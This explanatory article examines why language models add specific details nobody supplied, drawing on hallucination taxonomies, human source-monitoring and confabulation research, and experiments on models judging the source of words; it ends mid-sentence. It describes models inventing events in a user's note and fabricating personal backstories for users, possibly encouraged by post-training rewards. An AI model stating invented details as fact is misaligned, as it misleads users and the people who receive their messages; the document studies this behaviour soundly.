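# Why Language Models Add Specific Details That Nobody Supplied

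## What counts as a detail nobody supplied, and how is it different from a factual error?

Large language models often put specific details in their answers that no user, document or tool gave them, such as a name, a date, a quotation, a figure or a small scene. Someone who asks for a thank-you note to a friend may get one that mentions a day of the week and a piece of furniture, neither of which was in the request. Researchers usually call this *hallucination*, a broad term for fluent output that is false or unsupported. The term covers different kinds of faults, and adding a detail nobody supplied is different from getting a fact about the world wrong.

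### How a model writes

A model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. At each step, it computes a probability for every token that could come next. The software then picks one, usually from among the most likely, and adds it to the text before the next step. The model's *context* is everything it can read while doing this: the user's message, any documents or images, the results of tools such as a web search, and its own output so far. Hajji, Bouguerra and Arnez (2025) point out in *The Map of Misbelief* that each new token becomes a fixed part of the context for all later ones, so an early error can compound. For example, once the first sentence of a note mentions a piano, a second sentence about the stairs is a natural continuation. The *supplied material* is everything in the context that the model received for the task, which excludes its own output.

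A model can also draw on its *learned knowledge*, which is what it can recall from its weights, the numbers that training adjusts. *A Survey on Hallucination in Large Language Models* (Huang, Yu and colleagues, 2023) divides that training into stages. In *pretraining*, the model learns to predict the next token across a very large body of text, and picks up grammar and many facts. The resulting model is good at completing text, but not necessarily at doing what a user asks. Developers therefore train it further on pairs of instructions and good responses, and then on human feedback. People rank alternative answers, a *reward model* learns to predict their rankings, and the developers adjust the main model so that its answers score well. These later stages are called *post-training*, and developers increasingly use them to make models more capable, according to heise online's *AI Safety Report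 2026*, a news article on an international scientific assessment.

A language model produces every word by the same calculation, whether the word copies the user's message, recalls a fact or merely fits the sentence, and the finished text doesn't show which. There are three main possible explanations for why words that merely fit the sentence appear as statements of fact. Pretraining favours a likely continuation whether or not anyone has supplied the facts for it, so the model may fill gaps by default. The context mixes supplied text with the model's own, so the model may fail to distinguish the two. Post-training may also have rewarded more detail than the model could support. These explanations are compatible, which makes them hard to tell apart.

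### A definition, and a note to Ana

Suppose a user types: "Write a short thank-you note to Ana, who helped me move house." The model's note thanks Ana for her help and adds that the user still can't believe she carried the piano on Saturday. The piano and the Saturday are *embellishments*. A detail is an embellishment if it meets five conditions:

- It is specific. "You were a huge help" commits the user to almost nothing, while "the piano" can turn out to be wrong.
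- Nobody supplied it. The request has no piano in it and no day.
- The model does not recall it. No training text could have taught the model about this particular house move.
- Nobody asked for invention.
- The text states it as fact.

A detail nobody supplied can be true or false. A *factual error* is a claim that is false about the world, whatever its origin, so a detail can be unsupplied, a factual error, both or neither. Some more background to the example illustrates all four cases. The user also wrote that Ana drove the van, but this was wrong because the user misremembered and her brother drove it. The move did take place on a Saturday, and the user does not own a piano.

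| | True | False |
|---|---|---|
| **The supplied material supports it** | Ana helped with the move | Ana drove the van |
| **The supplied material does not support it** | It happened on Saturday | Ana carried the piano |

The van is a factual error that the model copied from the supplied material. *Faithfulness* means agreement between an output and that material, so the sentence about the van is faithful even though it is false. The model added Saturday without a source and happened to be right. A user has no reason to object to it, but if the next move falls on a Tuesday, the same way of writing will probably produce the wrong day. A test that only checks whether claims are true would count Saturday as a success.

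*The Personalization Mirage* (Sun, Zhang and Sheng, 2026) tests what models write about a user from little evidence. Each of its 150 invented users has a profile of 15 attributes, and the model is given three facts from it. An automatic judge has the full profile, but it marks any claim that goes beyond the three facts as unsupported, even if the claim happens to match the profile. The model didn't have the rest of the profile when it wrote the claim.

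Real summaries contain many examples of the bottom row of the table. Cao, Dong and Cheung (2021), in *Hallucinated but Factual! Inspecting the Factuality of Hallucinations in Abstractive Summarization*, labelled the 2,838 names, places, dates and numbers in 800 machine-written summaries of BBC articles. The article supported about 68% of them. Another 15.5% were additions that proved true, and 14.8% were additions that were false or that no search could confirm, so about half of the additions were true. Maynez, Narayan and colleagues (2020), in *On Faithfulness and Factuality in Abstractive Summarization*, had used the same collection of articles and found over 90% of additions erroneous. Part of the gap probably comes from the unit of counting. Maynez and colleagues' annotators judged whole summaries, so one wrong name could make a whole summary count as erroneous, whereas Cao and colleagues'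 judged each name separately. The summarizers in both studies are long obsolete, so these rates don't describe current models.

Cao and colleagues could also settle most of their cases with a search engine, because the articles were about public events. A search wouldn't help with Ana's note, because only she and the user know whether there was a piano. But anyone who reads the request can see that it doesn't mention one, so it is often easier to check whether a detail is supported than whether it is true.

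### Hard cases

If the user asks for a short story in which Ana moves house, inventing a piano is part of the task. Maynez and colleagues say that open-ended writing requires invention, and *HAD* (Xu, Hu and colleagues, 2025), a scheme of eleven hallucination types, exempts creative fiction from its category of fabrication. *EUDAIMONIA* (2026), an evaluation of undesirable behaviour in conversation, makes a similar exemption for assistants that claim a life story. Its automatic grader looks for invented backstories but skips any exchange in which the user explicitly asked for role-play. Without such a request, a backstory is an unusually clear case of embellishment, because a model has no personal history to report. *Relational Positioning as a Measurable Risk Object* (2026) describes invented pets, a recent breakup and a working-class upbringing with a specific mother, all in replies to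 users who had shared an experience and asked for a response in kind, which is hardly a request to make up a life.

A thank-you note is a harder case than either. The user has given one line and wants several, so the model can add wording, but it shouldn't add events, because the note will go out under the user's name to a real person who was there. Unless the user signals that invention is welcome, the piano counts as a detail nobody supplied.

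Suppose the note thanks Ana for lifting all those boxes. The user didn't mention boxes either. Sun and colleagues sort claims into four classes: *grounded* claims restate what the user said, *reasonable* ones extend it by a single common-sense step, *stereotype* claims substitute a group's typical traits for evidence about the individual, and *fabricated* ones have no basis. They accept the first two. Boxes are reasonable, since house moves nearly always involve them. *The Gray Zone of Faithfulness* (Ding, Luo and colleagues, 2025) sets a stricter standard for summaries, under which the document must logically imply the sentence. Boxes would fail that standard, because helping with a move does not logically imply them. For everyday requests, the looser rule seems better, so that a detail has a basis if nearly any reader of the same message would infer it. Saturday is a good guess, since many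 people move at weekends, but it fails this test because nothing in the message suggests that this move happened on one.

The line between a reasonable step and a guess is fuzzy, and Sun and colleagues say that models err there most often. In a sample of 400 claims, a human annotator and the automatic judge chose the same class for 89.8% and agreed on whether the claim was acceptable for 95.0%. Most of their disagreements were between neighbouring classes. Because both followed the same written rules, their agreement is evidence that the line is usable, but it doesn't show whether the line is in the right place.

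True additions from learned knowledge cause more trouble. In one of Cao and colleagues' examples the article speaks only of "Mr Juncker", and the summary calls him European Commission President Jean-Claude Juncker. Nobody supplied the title or the first name, but a model that has learned them is recalling, so this is no embellishment. Ding and colleagues give such cases a formal class. Write *D* for the source document, *E* for knowledge about the world, *s* for a sentence of the summary, and ⊨ for "logically implies". Then:

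- *s* is *out-dependent* if D ⊭ s but E ∪ D ⊨ s, so that the document alone does not establish it and the document plus outside knowledge does.
- *s* is *fabricated* if D ⊭ s, D ⊭ ¬s and E ∪ D ⊭ s, so that the document neither implies nor contradicts it and outside knowledge does not help.

A summary that credits the golfer Jack Nicklaus with Masters wins, when the document mentions only green jackets, is out-dependent: it adds a fact recalled from outside the document. Across 2,044 summary sentences from a range of models, about 9% were out-dependent and 12% fabricated, so a reported error rate can change substantially depending on whether recalled facts count as errors. Whether such facts are welcome depends on the task. Maynez and colleagues defended them in summaries as long as they are true, but noted that the field had no consensus.

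The definition of embellishment uses *K*, what the model has learned, where Ding and colleagues use *E*. This changes how two kinds of case are classified. A true public fact that the model never learned and hit on by chance is out-dependent for them and an embellishment here. A popular myth that the model absorbed from its training text is fabricated for them and a recalled factual error here. The drawback is that nobody can look up *K*, whereas anyone can look up *E*. In an example from Maynez and colleagues, a model's summary of an article about the London mayoral election correctly gives the year as 2016, although the article does not mention it. The same sentence also names a Conservative MP called Zac Goldwin, who does not exist. We can't tell from the text alone whether the model recalled the year or guessed it. Private details like Ana's piano are less ambiguous for research, because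 the model can't have recalled them.

The last hard case is a note that thanks Ana for her help on "[date]". The visible placeholder asserts nothing, so it falls outside the definition. It is close to *abstention*, saying that information is missing instead of answering. An open guess ("was it Saturday?") also falls outside the definition. Liu, Gangal and colleagues (2025), in *A Unified Definition of Hallucination*, likewise insist that evaluators distinguish "X is true" from "X is likely true". Kim, Gal and colleagues (2026), in *What Hallucinations Have We Measured?*, exclude expressed uncertainty from hallucination because, unlike a confident statement, it gives the reader a cue to check. When they audited papers with "hallucination" in the title from five leading conferences, only 35% defined it as a confident or plausible error.

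### Where the established distinctions put the piano

Maynez and colleagues distinguished two kinds of hallucination in summaries. An *intrinsic* hallucination misrepresents information in the source, and an *extrinsic* one adds information that cannot be inferred from it. Cossio (2025), in *A comprehensive taxonomy of hallucinations in Large Language Models*, illustrates the intrinsic kind with a summary claiming that the US drug regulator rejected the first Ebola vaccine, when the source article reported that the regulator approved it in 2019. A note regretting Ana's absence from the move would contain an intrinsic hallucination, whereas the piano is extrinsic because nothing in the source implies it.

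That vocabulary assumes a source document, but people soon began asking models questions without supplying one. Terms also varied, and *Survey of Hallucination in Natural Language Generation* (2022) noted that researchers described the phenomenon as faithfulness, factual errors or factual consistency. Huang and colleagues proposed classifying hallucinations by the standard they fail to meet. *Factuality* hallucinations conflict with real-world facts or have no verifiable basis, such as a model's claim that building the Eiffel Tower wiped out the "Parisian tiger". *Faithfulness* hallucinations depart from the user's instruction, the context or the output's own logic. The survey *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* (2026) still uses this classification.

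Bang, Ji and colleagues (2025), in *HalluLens*, object to using truth as the test for hallucination. They redefine extrinsic hallucination as content that is inconsistent with the training data and that the input neither supports nor refutes. If a model whose training data ended in September 2023 is asked in late 2024 where the latest Summer Olympics took place, it answers Tokyo. The answer is false, since Paris had hosted them by then, but they don't call it a hallucination because it agrees with what the model learned. If the same model is asked about Storyhouse, a nonexistent bookstore in Hong Kong, it may praise the shop's unique collections, which they do call a hallucination. *How Do Uncertainty Estimators Align with Hallucination Occurrence in LLMs?* (2026) also separates hallucination from factuality in this way. The definition of embellishment is similar, since it depends on where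 a detail came from.

But the schemes classify the piano differently. It is extrinsic for Maynez and colleagues but intrinsic for Hajji and colleagues, who count cases where the model invents something the context omits. Bang and colleagues' wording allows either, because their intrinsic class includes content that the input does not support. In Xu and colleagues' scheme, it could fall under faithfulness as "baseless information" or under factuality as an invented claim about a real entity. Anyone comparing extrinsic hallucination rates from two papers should check how each paper uses the term.

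Liu and colleagues explain why such clashes keep happening. Suppose a model is given a passage saying that Sherlock Holmes lives at 221B Baker Street and, when asked where he lives, replies that he is fictional and has no address. A summarization researcher would call that a hallucination because it contradicts the passage, while a researcher on general question answering would not, because it is true in the real world. Liu and colleagues therefore ask evaluators to specify a reference world *W*, the part of it the model can see, and a policy *P* for conflicts between sources. A function *T* then labels each *atomic claim*, the smallest statement that can be checked on its own, as true, false or unknown, and an output counts as a hallucination if at least one of its claims is false.

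This definition doesn't fit embellishments well. If *W* is the user's message, the piano and the Saturday are both unknown, so the note contains no hallucination. If *W* is the actual house move, the piano is false but the Saturday is true, so only the piano counts as a hallucination. An evaluator could catch both by adding a rule that the message is complete and anything it leaves out is false. But that rule would also mark the boxes as hallucinated and, in a news summary, Mr Juncker's first name. Evaluators therefore need to judge whether a detail is supported separately from whether it is true.

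### Confabulation and semantic illusion

In October 2026 Kim and colleagues proposed sorting wrong answers by whether the model can answer correctly when asked again. They take a question that a model has answered incorrectly and repeat it in other words that add no hints, with different instructions, and with different settings for the random choice of tokens. They call the error a *semantic illusion* if any attempt yields the right answer. If none does, they call it a *confabulation* when every attempt is confident and *expressed uncertainty* when at least one attempt expresses uncertainty. The term "semantic illusion" comes from an old experiment in which people asked how many animals of each kind Moses took on the ark answered "two", although they knew that it was Noah. "Confabulation" is the clinical word for false memories that people produce without intent to deceive.

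Kim and colleagues ran the test with trivia questions on two small open models, Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 3 12B. Of the wrong answers, 62% were semantic illusions, 36% were confabulations and 2% expressed uncertainty. When they added an instruction inviting the model to say "I don't know" if uncertain, semantic illusions stayed at about the same level (64%), confabulations fell to 4% and expressed uncertainty rose to 32%. A confabulation is an error that persisted through everything the researchers tried, so the label depends on what they tried. They note that testing more variants can turn a confabulation into a semantic illusion but never the reverse, and they therefore treat the confabulation rate as an upper bound on what the model cannot reach.

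The invented day in Ana's note resembles a pure confabulation in that no rephrasing can recover a fact the model never had, but the model can avoid the invention by leaving the day out. The fall from 36% to 4% suggests that permission to admit ignorance is enough to prevent many trivia errors, too. Other embellishments are semantic illusions. For example, a model might include a wrong birth year that it never read anywhere in a sketch of a well-known chemist, but give the right one when the user asks for it directly. Some confabulations are not embellishments. A model may repeat a myth under every phrasing because the myth was common in the training text and the model learned it.

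The test also doesn't cover the lucky Saturday, because it starts only from wrong answers. Chance can also make it credit a model with knowledge the model lacks. Suppose the move was on a Tuesday and the model picks a day at random each time someone asks. Over ten rephrasings, the chance that Tuesday comes up at least once is 1 − (6/7)¹⁰, or about 79%. The test would then classify the error as a semantic illusion, meaning the model could access the right answer after all, even though it never knew it. This should hardly affect Kim and colleagues' figures, because trivia questions seldom have only seven possible answers. It is a bigger problem for embellishments, which often contain weekdays, small numbers and common first names that a model can easily get right by chance.

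## How do people keep track of where a detail came from?

Whether a detail is an embellishment depends on where it came from. People face a similar question about their own memories, for instance when they wonder whether they took a pill or only thought about taking it. Psychologists call judging where a memory came from *source monitoring*. One part of this is *reality monitoring*, which means distinguishing what one perceived from what one imagined or thought. Marcia Johnson and Carol Raye introduced that term in 1981.

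*Source Monitoring*, an encyclopedia article by Johnson and Mitchell, describes several earlier experiments in which people readily added material to their memories. People who hear "thread", "haystack" and "sharp" can later remember hearing "needle". People who hear that a man dropped a delicate glass pitcher often remember hearing that he broke it. People who waited briefly in an office were likely to forget that it contained a skull and to remember books that were not there. Koriat, Pansky and Goldsmith (2011) raise the objection that a list of 15 or so words, all related to one absent word, may not represent everyday remembering. The pitcher and office experiments are closer to everyday remembering than the word lists are.

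Johnson writes in the Association for Psychological Science's *Presidential Column* that this view of memory bothered her. If people construct so much of what they remember, something must keep their memories from becoming fabrications, and she and Raye began to investigate what it was.

### Memories carry no label

Johnson, Hashtroudi and Lindsay set out the *source monitoring framework* in 1993. It starts from the idea that a memory does not normally carry a label stating its origin, so people infer the origin from what the memory contains. *Monitoring what is real*, a paper on reality monitoring errors, lists four kinds of clue:

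- the place and time of the event
- sensory detail, such as colour or pitch
- meaning and emotion
- traces of mental work, such as reasoning about the event

Someone who remembers the sound of a news story but no pictures, for example, may conclude that it came from the radio.

Memories of perceived events tend to contain more sensory, spatial and temporal detail, while memories of imagined events tend to contain more traces of mental work. But some dreams are more vivid than some waking events, so any rule that sorts memories by their features will misclassify a few.

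Experimenters can make the two kinds of memory harder to tell apart by making them more alike. In one series of experiments, people heard a speaker say some words and imagined others. They later had more trouble telling which was which if they had imagined the words in the speaker's voice than in their own. Things people invented are also harder to recognise as inventions if they took less mental work. Johnson, Kahan and Raye found in 1984 that people had more trouble identifying the origin of their real dreams than of dreams they had made up on purpose, presumably because a real dream takes no deliberate effort.

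Most source judgements are what Johnson and Mitchell call *heuristic*: they are quick and rely on whatever features come to mind. A slower, *systematic* judgement also uses other memories and some reasoning. For example, someone who vividly remembers Frank talking to Paul at a party may reject the memory on recalling that Frank was out of town. People make systematic judgements mainly when a mistake would have serious consequences, and they make more errors when they are distracted or short of time. Even a quick source judgement takes longer than recognition. In experiments that made people answer at a signal, they recognised an item sooner than they could tell whether they had seen or imagined it.

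When the clues run out, people guess, and their guesses follow their expectations. *Does context recollection depend on the base-rate of contextual features?* reviews evidence that expectations change these guesses rather than the memory of the source. Researchers separate the two with a statistical model. In a simplified version, a person recognises a remark and has to say which of two people made it. With probability *d* they remember the speaker. Otherwise they guess, and the guess is right with probability *g*:

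P(correct) = d + (1 − d)g

Suppose the speakers are a doctor and a lawyer, and a person remembers who made a medical remark half the time (*d* = 0.5). When they don't remember, they guess "the doctor" nine times in ten. They will correctly attribute about 95% of the doctor's medical remarks but only 55% of the lawyer's. Their memory for the speaker is equally good in both cases, so a high score on expected sources can come largely from good guessing.

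Under the framework, accurate and mistaken attributions come from the same process. *The Cognitive Neuroscience of Source Memory* (Mitchell and MacPherson, 2017) introduces several relevant brain studies. In one, people made source errors when their brains reactivated material belonging to the wrong source. In another, true and false memories of an item's location activated the parahippocampal cortex, which processes places and context, to a similar degree. However, some false memories borrow features from a related real event, and for these the hippocampus, which binds an event's features together, was less active than for correct memories.

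A rich description is therefore weak evidence that someone saw the thing described. Schooler et al. (1986), in *Qualities of the unreal*, mention a witness who described a nonexistent tape recorder in detail. In their experiments, some people saw a road sign in a series of slides, while others encountered it only in a misleading question afterwards. When describing the sign, those who had not seen it hedged more, referred more to their own thinking and gave fewer sensory details. Yet readers of the descriptions could tell the two groups apart only somewhat better than chance.

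### Inventions that witnesses later remember

If the framework is right, people should sometimes mistake their own inventions for memories, especially if they pictured them clearly. Ackil and Zaragoza tested this in 1998 with a method called *forced confabulation*. *Factors affecting the forced confabulation effect*, by Riesthuis, Otgaar and colleagues (2023), describes the method and presents a meta-analysis of the experiments that followed. In the 1998 study, children and college students watched a nine-minute film clip, and an interviewer then asked them about things that were in it and things that were not. A typical question of the second kind, according to the review *External and internal influences yield similar memory effects*, asks what someone stole when nobody stole anything. One group had to answer every question, guessing when in doubt, and the other answered only when certain.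 A week later, the participants said which details they remembered discussing and which they remembered seeing. Those who had to guess remembered seeing some of their own inventions, and the children did so more than the students.

Chrobak and Zaragoza extended the method to whole events in 2008. Their participants watched a camp counsellor lose her balance, fall and knock food off a table. The interviewer told them, falsely, that a prank had caused the fall, and made them describe the prank and who had played it. After one week there was no robust sign that participants remembered the prank as real, but after eight weeks they did, often in detail. One explanation is that people more easily come to remember an invention as real when it helps explain something they saw. The delay also fits the source monitoring framework, if people forget the effort of inventing the prank sooner than they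 forget the prank. Participants also formed more false memories, and were more confident in them, when an interviewer said "that's right" after an invented answer.

Riesthuis and colleagues combined 25 results from 12 studies with 1,387 participants. They measured the effect on false memories as Hedges' *g*, the difference between two means divided by the pooled standard deviation. The average was 0.61, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.21 to 1.00, but it mixes two comparisons. Sixteen results compare forced inventions with a control condition, and their average is 0.87. The other nine compare forced inventions with voluntary ones, made by people who could have said "I don't know." Their average is −0.36, meaning that voluntary inventions led to more false memories than forced ones. Riesthuis and colleagues suggest that voluntary answers contain more of the sensory and contextual detail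 that real memories have. Selection could also contribute, since people who are free to decline probably answer only when something plausible comes to mind.

They also warn that the effect was clear when researchers compared conditions within the same person (1.12) but not when they compared different groups (0.32, with a confidence interval that includes zero). A question about what someone stole implies a theft, so part of the effect may come from hearing the question rather than from inventing an answer. This concern is reasonable, but 0.32 probably overstates it, because half of the 18 between-group results are comparisons with voluntary inventions, which pull the average down. Individual studies also differ so much that a new one could plausibly find no effect or a very large one.

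### Adding detail for an audience

People change details when they tell friends about their week, even though nobody forces them to. Marsh and Tversky (2004), in *Spinning the stories of our lives*, asked participants to record what, when and how they told others about events in their own lives. The participants labelled 61% of their retellings as distorted but only 42% as inaccurate. They exaggerated to entertain and simplified to inform. In-Mind's *Was that how it happened?*, an article on memory in conversation, reports that 76% of events told more than once changed between tellings, which the tellers attributed to different audiences. Tversky (2004), in *Narratives of Space, Time, and Life*, writes that people admit to distorting the details far more often than the "truth".

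The 61% includes distortions that left something out or played it down, so it doesn't measure how often people invented details. It also relies on what the tellers noticed, so it misses any added detail that they had come to believe. They could report the other distortions because they still knew what had happened. Someone can therefore add detail to please an audience without any failure of source monitoring.

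Telling a slanted version of a story can affect how the teller later remembers it. Tversky and Marsh (2000) ran four experiments, reported in *Biased Retellings of Events Yield Biased Memories*, in which participants read a story, wrote a biased letter about one of its characters and then recalled the original. The letters contained more of the details that suited their purpose, and more elaborations. In recalling the story, participants remembered more of what fitted the letter's slant and made errors in the same direction, although no one had suggested false details to them. Writing the letter had apparently given them a framework for the story, which they used to fill in what they had forgotten.

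### Choosing how exact to be

People who are unsure of a detail can often give a vaguer answer instead of risking a wrong one. Goldsmith, Koriat and Weinberg-Eliezer studied how people choose this level of precision, or *grain size*, in *Strategic Regulation of Grain Size in Memory Reporting* (2002). They propose that people give the most precise answer that passes a minimum level of confidence. Suppose a witness is 40% sure that an accident happened on Tuesday, 70% sure that it happened early in the week, and 95% sure that it happened that week. If the witness requires 65% confidence, the answer will be "early in the week". In the experiments, people answered each question at two levels of precision and then chose which answer to report. Their choices depended largely on how confident they were in the precise one.

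This model works poorly for people who know very little. Someone who is confident only that an event happened "in the last thirty years" can safely say so, but the answer is nearly useless. Ackerman and Goldsmith (2008), in *Control Over Grain Size in Memory Reporting*, therefore added a second requirement, that an answer must be informative enough to be worth giving. People who know too little can't give an answer that is both informative enough and one they are confident in. They often gave an answer more precise than their confidence justified, even though they were free to be vaguer. When they were allowed to say "I don't know", they often did.

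Listeners also give a speaker who wants to seem helpful a reason to be more exact than the evidence allows. Yaniv and Foster (1995), in *Graininess of Judgment Under Uncertainty*, found that people often preferred a narrow estimate that just missed the true value to a much wider one that contained it. Unlike someone who mistakes an invention for a memory, a speaker who responds to this preference may know that the answer is shaky.

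### Three accounts of clinical confabulation

Clinical confabulation often follows a burst aneurysm of the anterior communicating artery, which supplies parts of the frontal lobes and the nearby basal forebrain. It also occurs in some dementias. Patients tend to be very confident in what they say, even when shown evidence against it. By contrast, Mitchell and MacPherson describe patients with damage to both parietal lobes who judged where information came from as accurately as healthy people but were less sure of their answers.

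Kopelman (1987), in *Two Types of Confabulation*, distinguished *provoked* confabulations, which patients produce in reply to a question or memory test, from *spontaneous* ones, which they produce unprompted. He found that when patients with Korsakoff's syndrome or Alzheimer's disease recalled a story, their errors resembled those of healthy people after a week's delay, so provoked confabulation may be a normal response to a weak memory. Spontaneous confabulation is rarer, and Kopelman linked it to frontal damage combined with memory loss. The main theories try to explain the spontaneous form.

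Suppose a retired baker in hospital says that he spent the morning at work. On a *monitoring* account, which Johnson and Raye favour, the thought of the bakery comes to mind as it might for anyone, but he fails to check it against what else he knows, such as the fact that he is in a hospital bed. This account predicts errors with many kinds of content, including things he only imagined or heard about. It also predicts that he will accept false statements from other people, because the fault lies in the checking.

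A *retrieval* account places the fault earlier, in the search for the memory. The patient tries to recall this particular morning, but he directs the search so poorly that he recalls a typical one. If so, he should do worst with open questions, which leave the search to him, and better with questions that contain specific cues. Moscovitch's influential version combines poor search with poor monitoring, so evidence of a monitoring failure does not refute it.

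Schnider and colleagues argue instead that patients *confuse past and present*. The baker really did spend many mornings at work, and his brain fails to suppress a memory that no longer applies. If so, confabulations should usually trace back to real events. In *The Mechanisms of Spontaneous and Provoked Confabulations* (1996), they showed patients a long run of pictures and asked which ones had repeated. They later showed the same pictures again and asked only about repeats within the new run. Patients who confabulated spontaneously wrongly picked many pictures that they had seen in the earlier run but that had not repeated in the new one. Other patients with severe memory loss did not. Provoked confabulations did not follow this pattern, which supports treating the two forms separately.

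In *Mechanisms of Spontaneous Confabulations*, Gilboa and colleagues (2006) asked patients to retell fairy tales and Bible stories. Those who confabulated about their own lives also made odd errors in the stories. Confusion about time can't easily explain these errors, because the events in the stories were never part of the patients' past. The errors could come from a failure to search memory properly or to check what was recalled, since retelling a story requires both.

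Kan and colleagues (2010) tried to isolate checking in *Memory Monitoring Failure in Confabulation* by asking participants to judge whether statements were true, so they did not have to search for an answer. The researchers used semantic illusions like the one about Moses and the ark, and varied how closely the wrong name resembled the right one, from a near match such as Moses for Noah to an unrelated name. Everyone accepted more false statements when the match was close. Patients had more trouble than healthy people with related names whether or not they confabulated, but only those who confabulated also accepted an unusual number of unrelated names.

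An unrelated name should fail even a quick check, so this result is good evidence that the patients' checking was impaired, including for facts unrelated to their own past. It is weaker evidence about how confabulations begin, because accepting someone else's false statement is different from producing one. Poor checking also doesn't explain where a patient's story comes from.

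## Can a language model tell what it was given from what it made up?

Unlike a memory, the text in a model's context carries some labels showing its source. Chat software marks each message as written by the user, a tool or the model, and the model reads these markers along with the words. A model drafting the note to Ana could therefore check the user's message, find no mention of a piano and leave the piano out.

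The markers identify who wrote a message, but not where the writer got the details. A detail in a model's answer can have five origins:

| Origin | Example from Ana's note | Where to check it |
|---|---|---|
| The user | Ana helped with the move | The user's message |
| A document or tool | The date on an attached invoice from the van hire firm | The invoice |
| Learned knowledge | Leeds, the user's new home, is in Yorkshire | A reference work, but nothing in the context |
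| The model's earlier output | The piano in a second draft, copied from the first | The first draft, which had no basis for it |
| None | The piano in the first draft | Nowhere |

A model can lose track of these origins at three points:

- It may not represent the origin at all. Nothing in its activations (the numbers it computes while processing text) then distinguishes the piano from the help that the user mentioned.
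- It may represent the origin but not use it while writing. If someone asked whether the user had mentioned a piano, the model would answer no, yet it puts one in the note.
- It may use the origin but not mark it in the text. For example, it may take figures from a report wherever the report has them and estimate the rest, but present both in the same way.

A reader can't tell these failures apart, because in each, the model states an unsupported detail as fact. Strictly speaking, the model has lost track only if it doesn't represent which details it was given. If it could have answered correctly about the piano but wrote it in anyway, it may have filled a gap by default or followed a habit that post-training rewarded.

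Two parts of the human theory don't carry over to models. A person can't replay a past event, but a model can consult the whole conversation at every step, as long as it fits in the context. A model also has none of the sensory clues that people use, since "piano" is the same token whether the user or the model wrote it.

Learned knowledge is the hardest origin to trace because it can match the supplied material. If a model summarises an encyclopedia article that was also in its training data, it may recall the facts instead of reading them, and the summary looks the same either way. Yu, Xing and colleagues (2026), in *The Attribution Blind Spot*, looked for an internal difference by comparing nine models' activations with and without a passage in the context. The comparison separated older Wikipedia passages, which they assumed were in the training data, from newer ones, which they assumed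 were not. They stress that this cannot certify which source a particular answer used. The assumption about the newer passages is also doubtful, because they date from after February 2018 and models released years later had probably trained on many of them. The method may therefore be detecting the age of the articles.

### Judging the source of a word

In *Reality Monitoring in Large Language Models*, Ranjan, Sokratous and Odegaard (2026) adapted a test from research on people. A model either received two related words and had to repeat the second, or received only the first and had to add a second of its own. It then judged whether the second word was "external" (supplied by the user) or "internal" (produced by the model), and rated its confidence. They ran the test on six open models from Google's Gemma 3 and Meta's Llama families.

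In the first experiment, the models made the judgement within the same short exchange, and all six identified their own words perfectly. That score is weak evidence on its own, because a model that always answered "internal" would also achieve it, and most of the models leaned towards that answer. Some also did well on supplied words. Llama 3.3 70B got 94% of these right when it did everything in one reply, and 100% when the steps came in separate messages. Gemma 3 12B got only 48% right with separate messages.

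Many errors on supplied words began before the source question, when a model wrote a different word instead of repeating the one it was given. Gemma 3 12B did this for 63% of supplied words when it had to complete the whole task in one reply. Calling the substitute "internal" is arguably correct, since the model produced it.

In the second experiment, the models worked through 10 or 20 pairs before judging any sources. Accuracy fell to about 48% for their own words, compared with 66% for supplied words. These averages include sessions with and without feedback on the models' answers. Without feedback, the gap was much wider, at 38% compared with 76%.

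With only two possible answers, every error about a model's own word attributes it to the user. Without feedback, the models credited the user with about 62% of the words they had produced themselves. But they also answered "external" for 76% of the words that the user really had supplied, which isn't much higher. A measure called *d′* separates the ability to tell the two kinds apart from a general preference for one answer. Let *H* be the share of its own words that a model calls internal, and *F* the share of supplied words that it wrongly calls internal. Then:

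d′ = z(H) − z(F)

Here *z* converts a proportion into the matching position on a standard normal curve. A model that answers "internal" equally often for both kinds of word scores 0, and one that gets 84% of each kind right scores about 2. Without feedback, most models scored close to 0. One version of Gemma 3 27B called all of its own words external in 376 of 400 sessions. Llama 3.3 70B was a clear exception, scoring 2.0 in the shorter sessions and 1.6 in the longer ones.

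The models were almost equally confident in their correct and incorrect answers, with average ratings that differed by 0.001 on a scale from 1 to 6. Feedback didn't reliably improve their answers. It raised Llama 3.3's score in the shorter sessions to 2.3, but Gemma 3 12B began to label its own words external and supplied words internal more often than not.

Text in the model's context does not fade during the delay in this experiment, as a person's memory would. If the whole session is still in the context, the model can tell whether a word was supplied by checking whether it appears in the user's message. Some sessions may have been cut short, because Ranjan and colleagues left the maximum context length at their software's default, and the earliest pairs would have dropped out of any session that exceeded it. Llama 3.3's good results suggest that missing text does not fully explain the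 other models' errors, and that those models often failed to use information they had.

If Ana's note goes through several drafts, a model with this weakness might treat the piano from its first draft as something the user said, and add more details about it. This mistake could explain why a model keeps an invented detail and adds to it, but not why it invented the detail in the first draft. Ranjan and colleagues also tested no frontier model, so their error rates are weak evidence about the strongest current systems.

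### Disowning words the model did not write

Developers and some users can write the beginning of a model's reply and have the model continue it. Researchers can use this technique, called *prefilling*, to test whether a model recognises words it didn't write. Lindsey (2026), in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, used it in experiments that Anthropic first released in 2025. Claude models read a sentence and had to say what word came to mind. Lindsey filled in an unrelated word, such as "bread", as the model's answer, then asked the model whether it had meant to say that or had said it by accident. The models typically replied that it was an accident.

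A model could reach that verdict by reading the conversation again and working out that "bread" was an unlikely reply. It could also consult what it had computed before the reply, including its prediction of what it was about to write. To see whether the earlier computation mattered, Lindsey changed it in three steps:

1. Record the model's activations when a user asks it to talk about bread.
2. Subtract its average activations for the same request about other words, which leaves a pattern specific to bread.
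3. Add this pattern to the model's activations on the original sentence, before the prefilled reply.

The models now accepted "bread" as intentional more often, even though the text stayed the same. Adding the pattern for an unrelated word did not have the same effect, and neither did adding the bread pattern only after the reply. Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 showed the largest change. In Lindsey's examples, the model also made up an explanation of why the word had come to mind.

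This is good evidence that the verdict depends partly on earlier activations and not only on the visible text. However, the same ability would not catch the piano. It detects whether a word matches what the model was about to write, and the piano does match because the model generated it, even though nothing the user said supports it.

In *From Simulation to Enaction*, G. and Lindsey (2026) ran a similar test on an open model, Llama 3.1 70B. This is the closest follow-up to the Claude experiment, but it isn't independent, because Lindsey worked on both. They asked the model to think of a food and explain why it was interesting, began its reply with "Haggis is", and later asked it whether someone had prefilled its answer. A model stores numbers for each token it processes and uses them at later steps. After the answer was finished, they replaced the numbers stored for the user's request with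 those from a different request, "Describe haggis".

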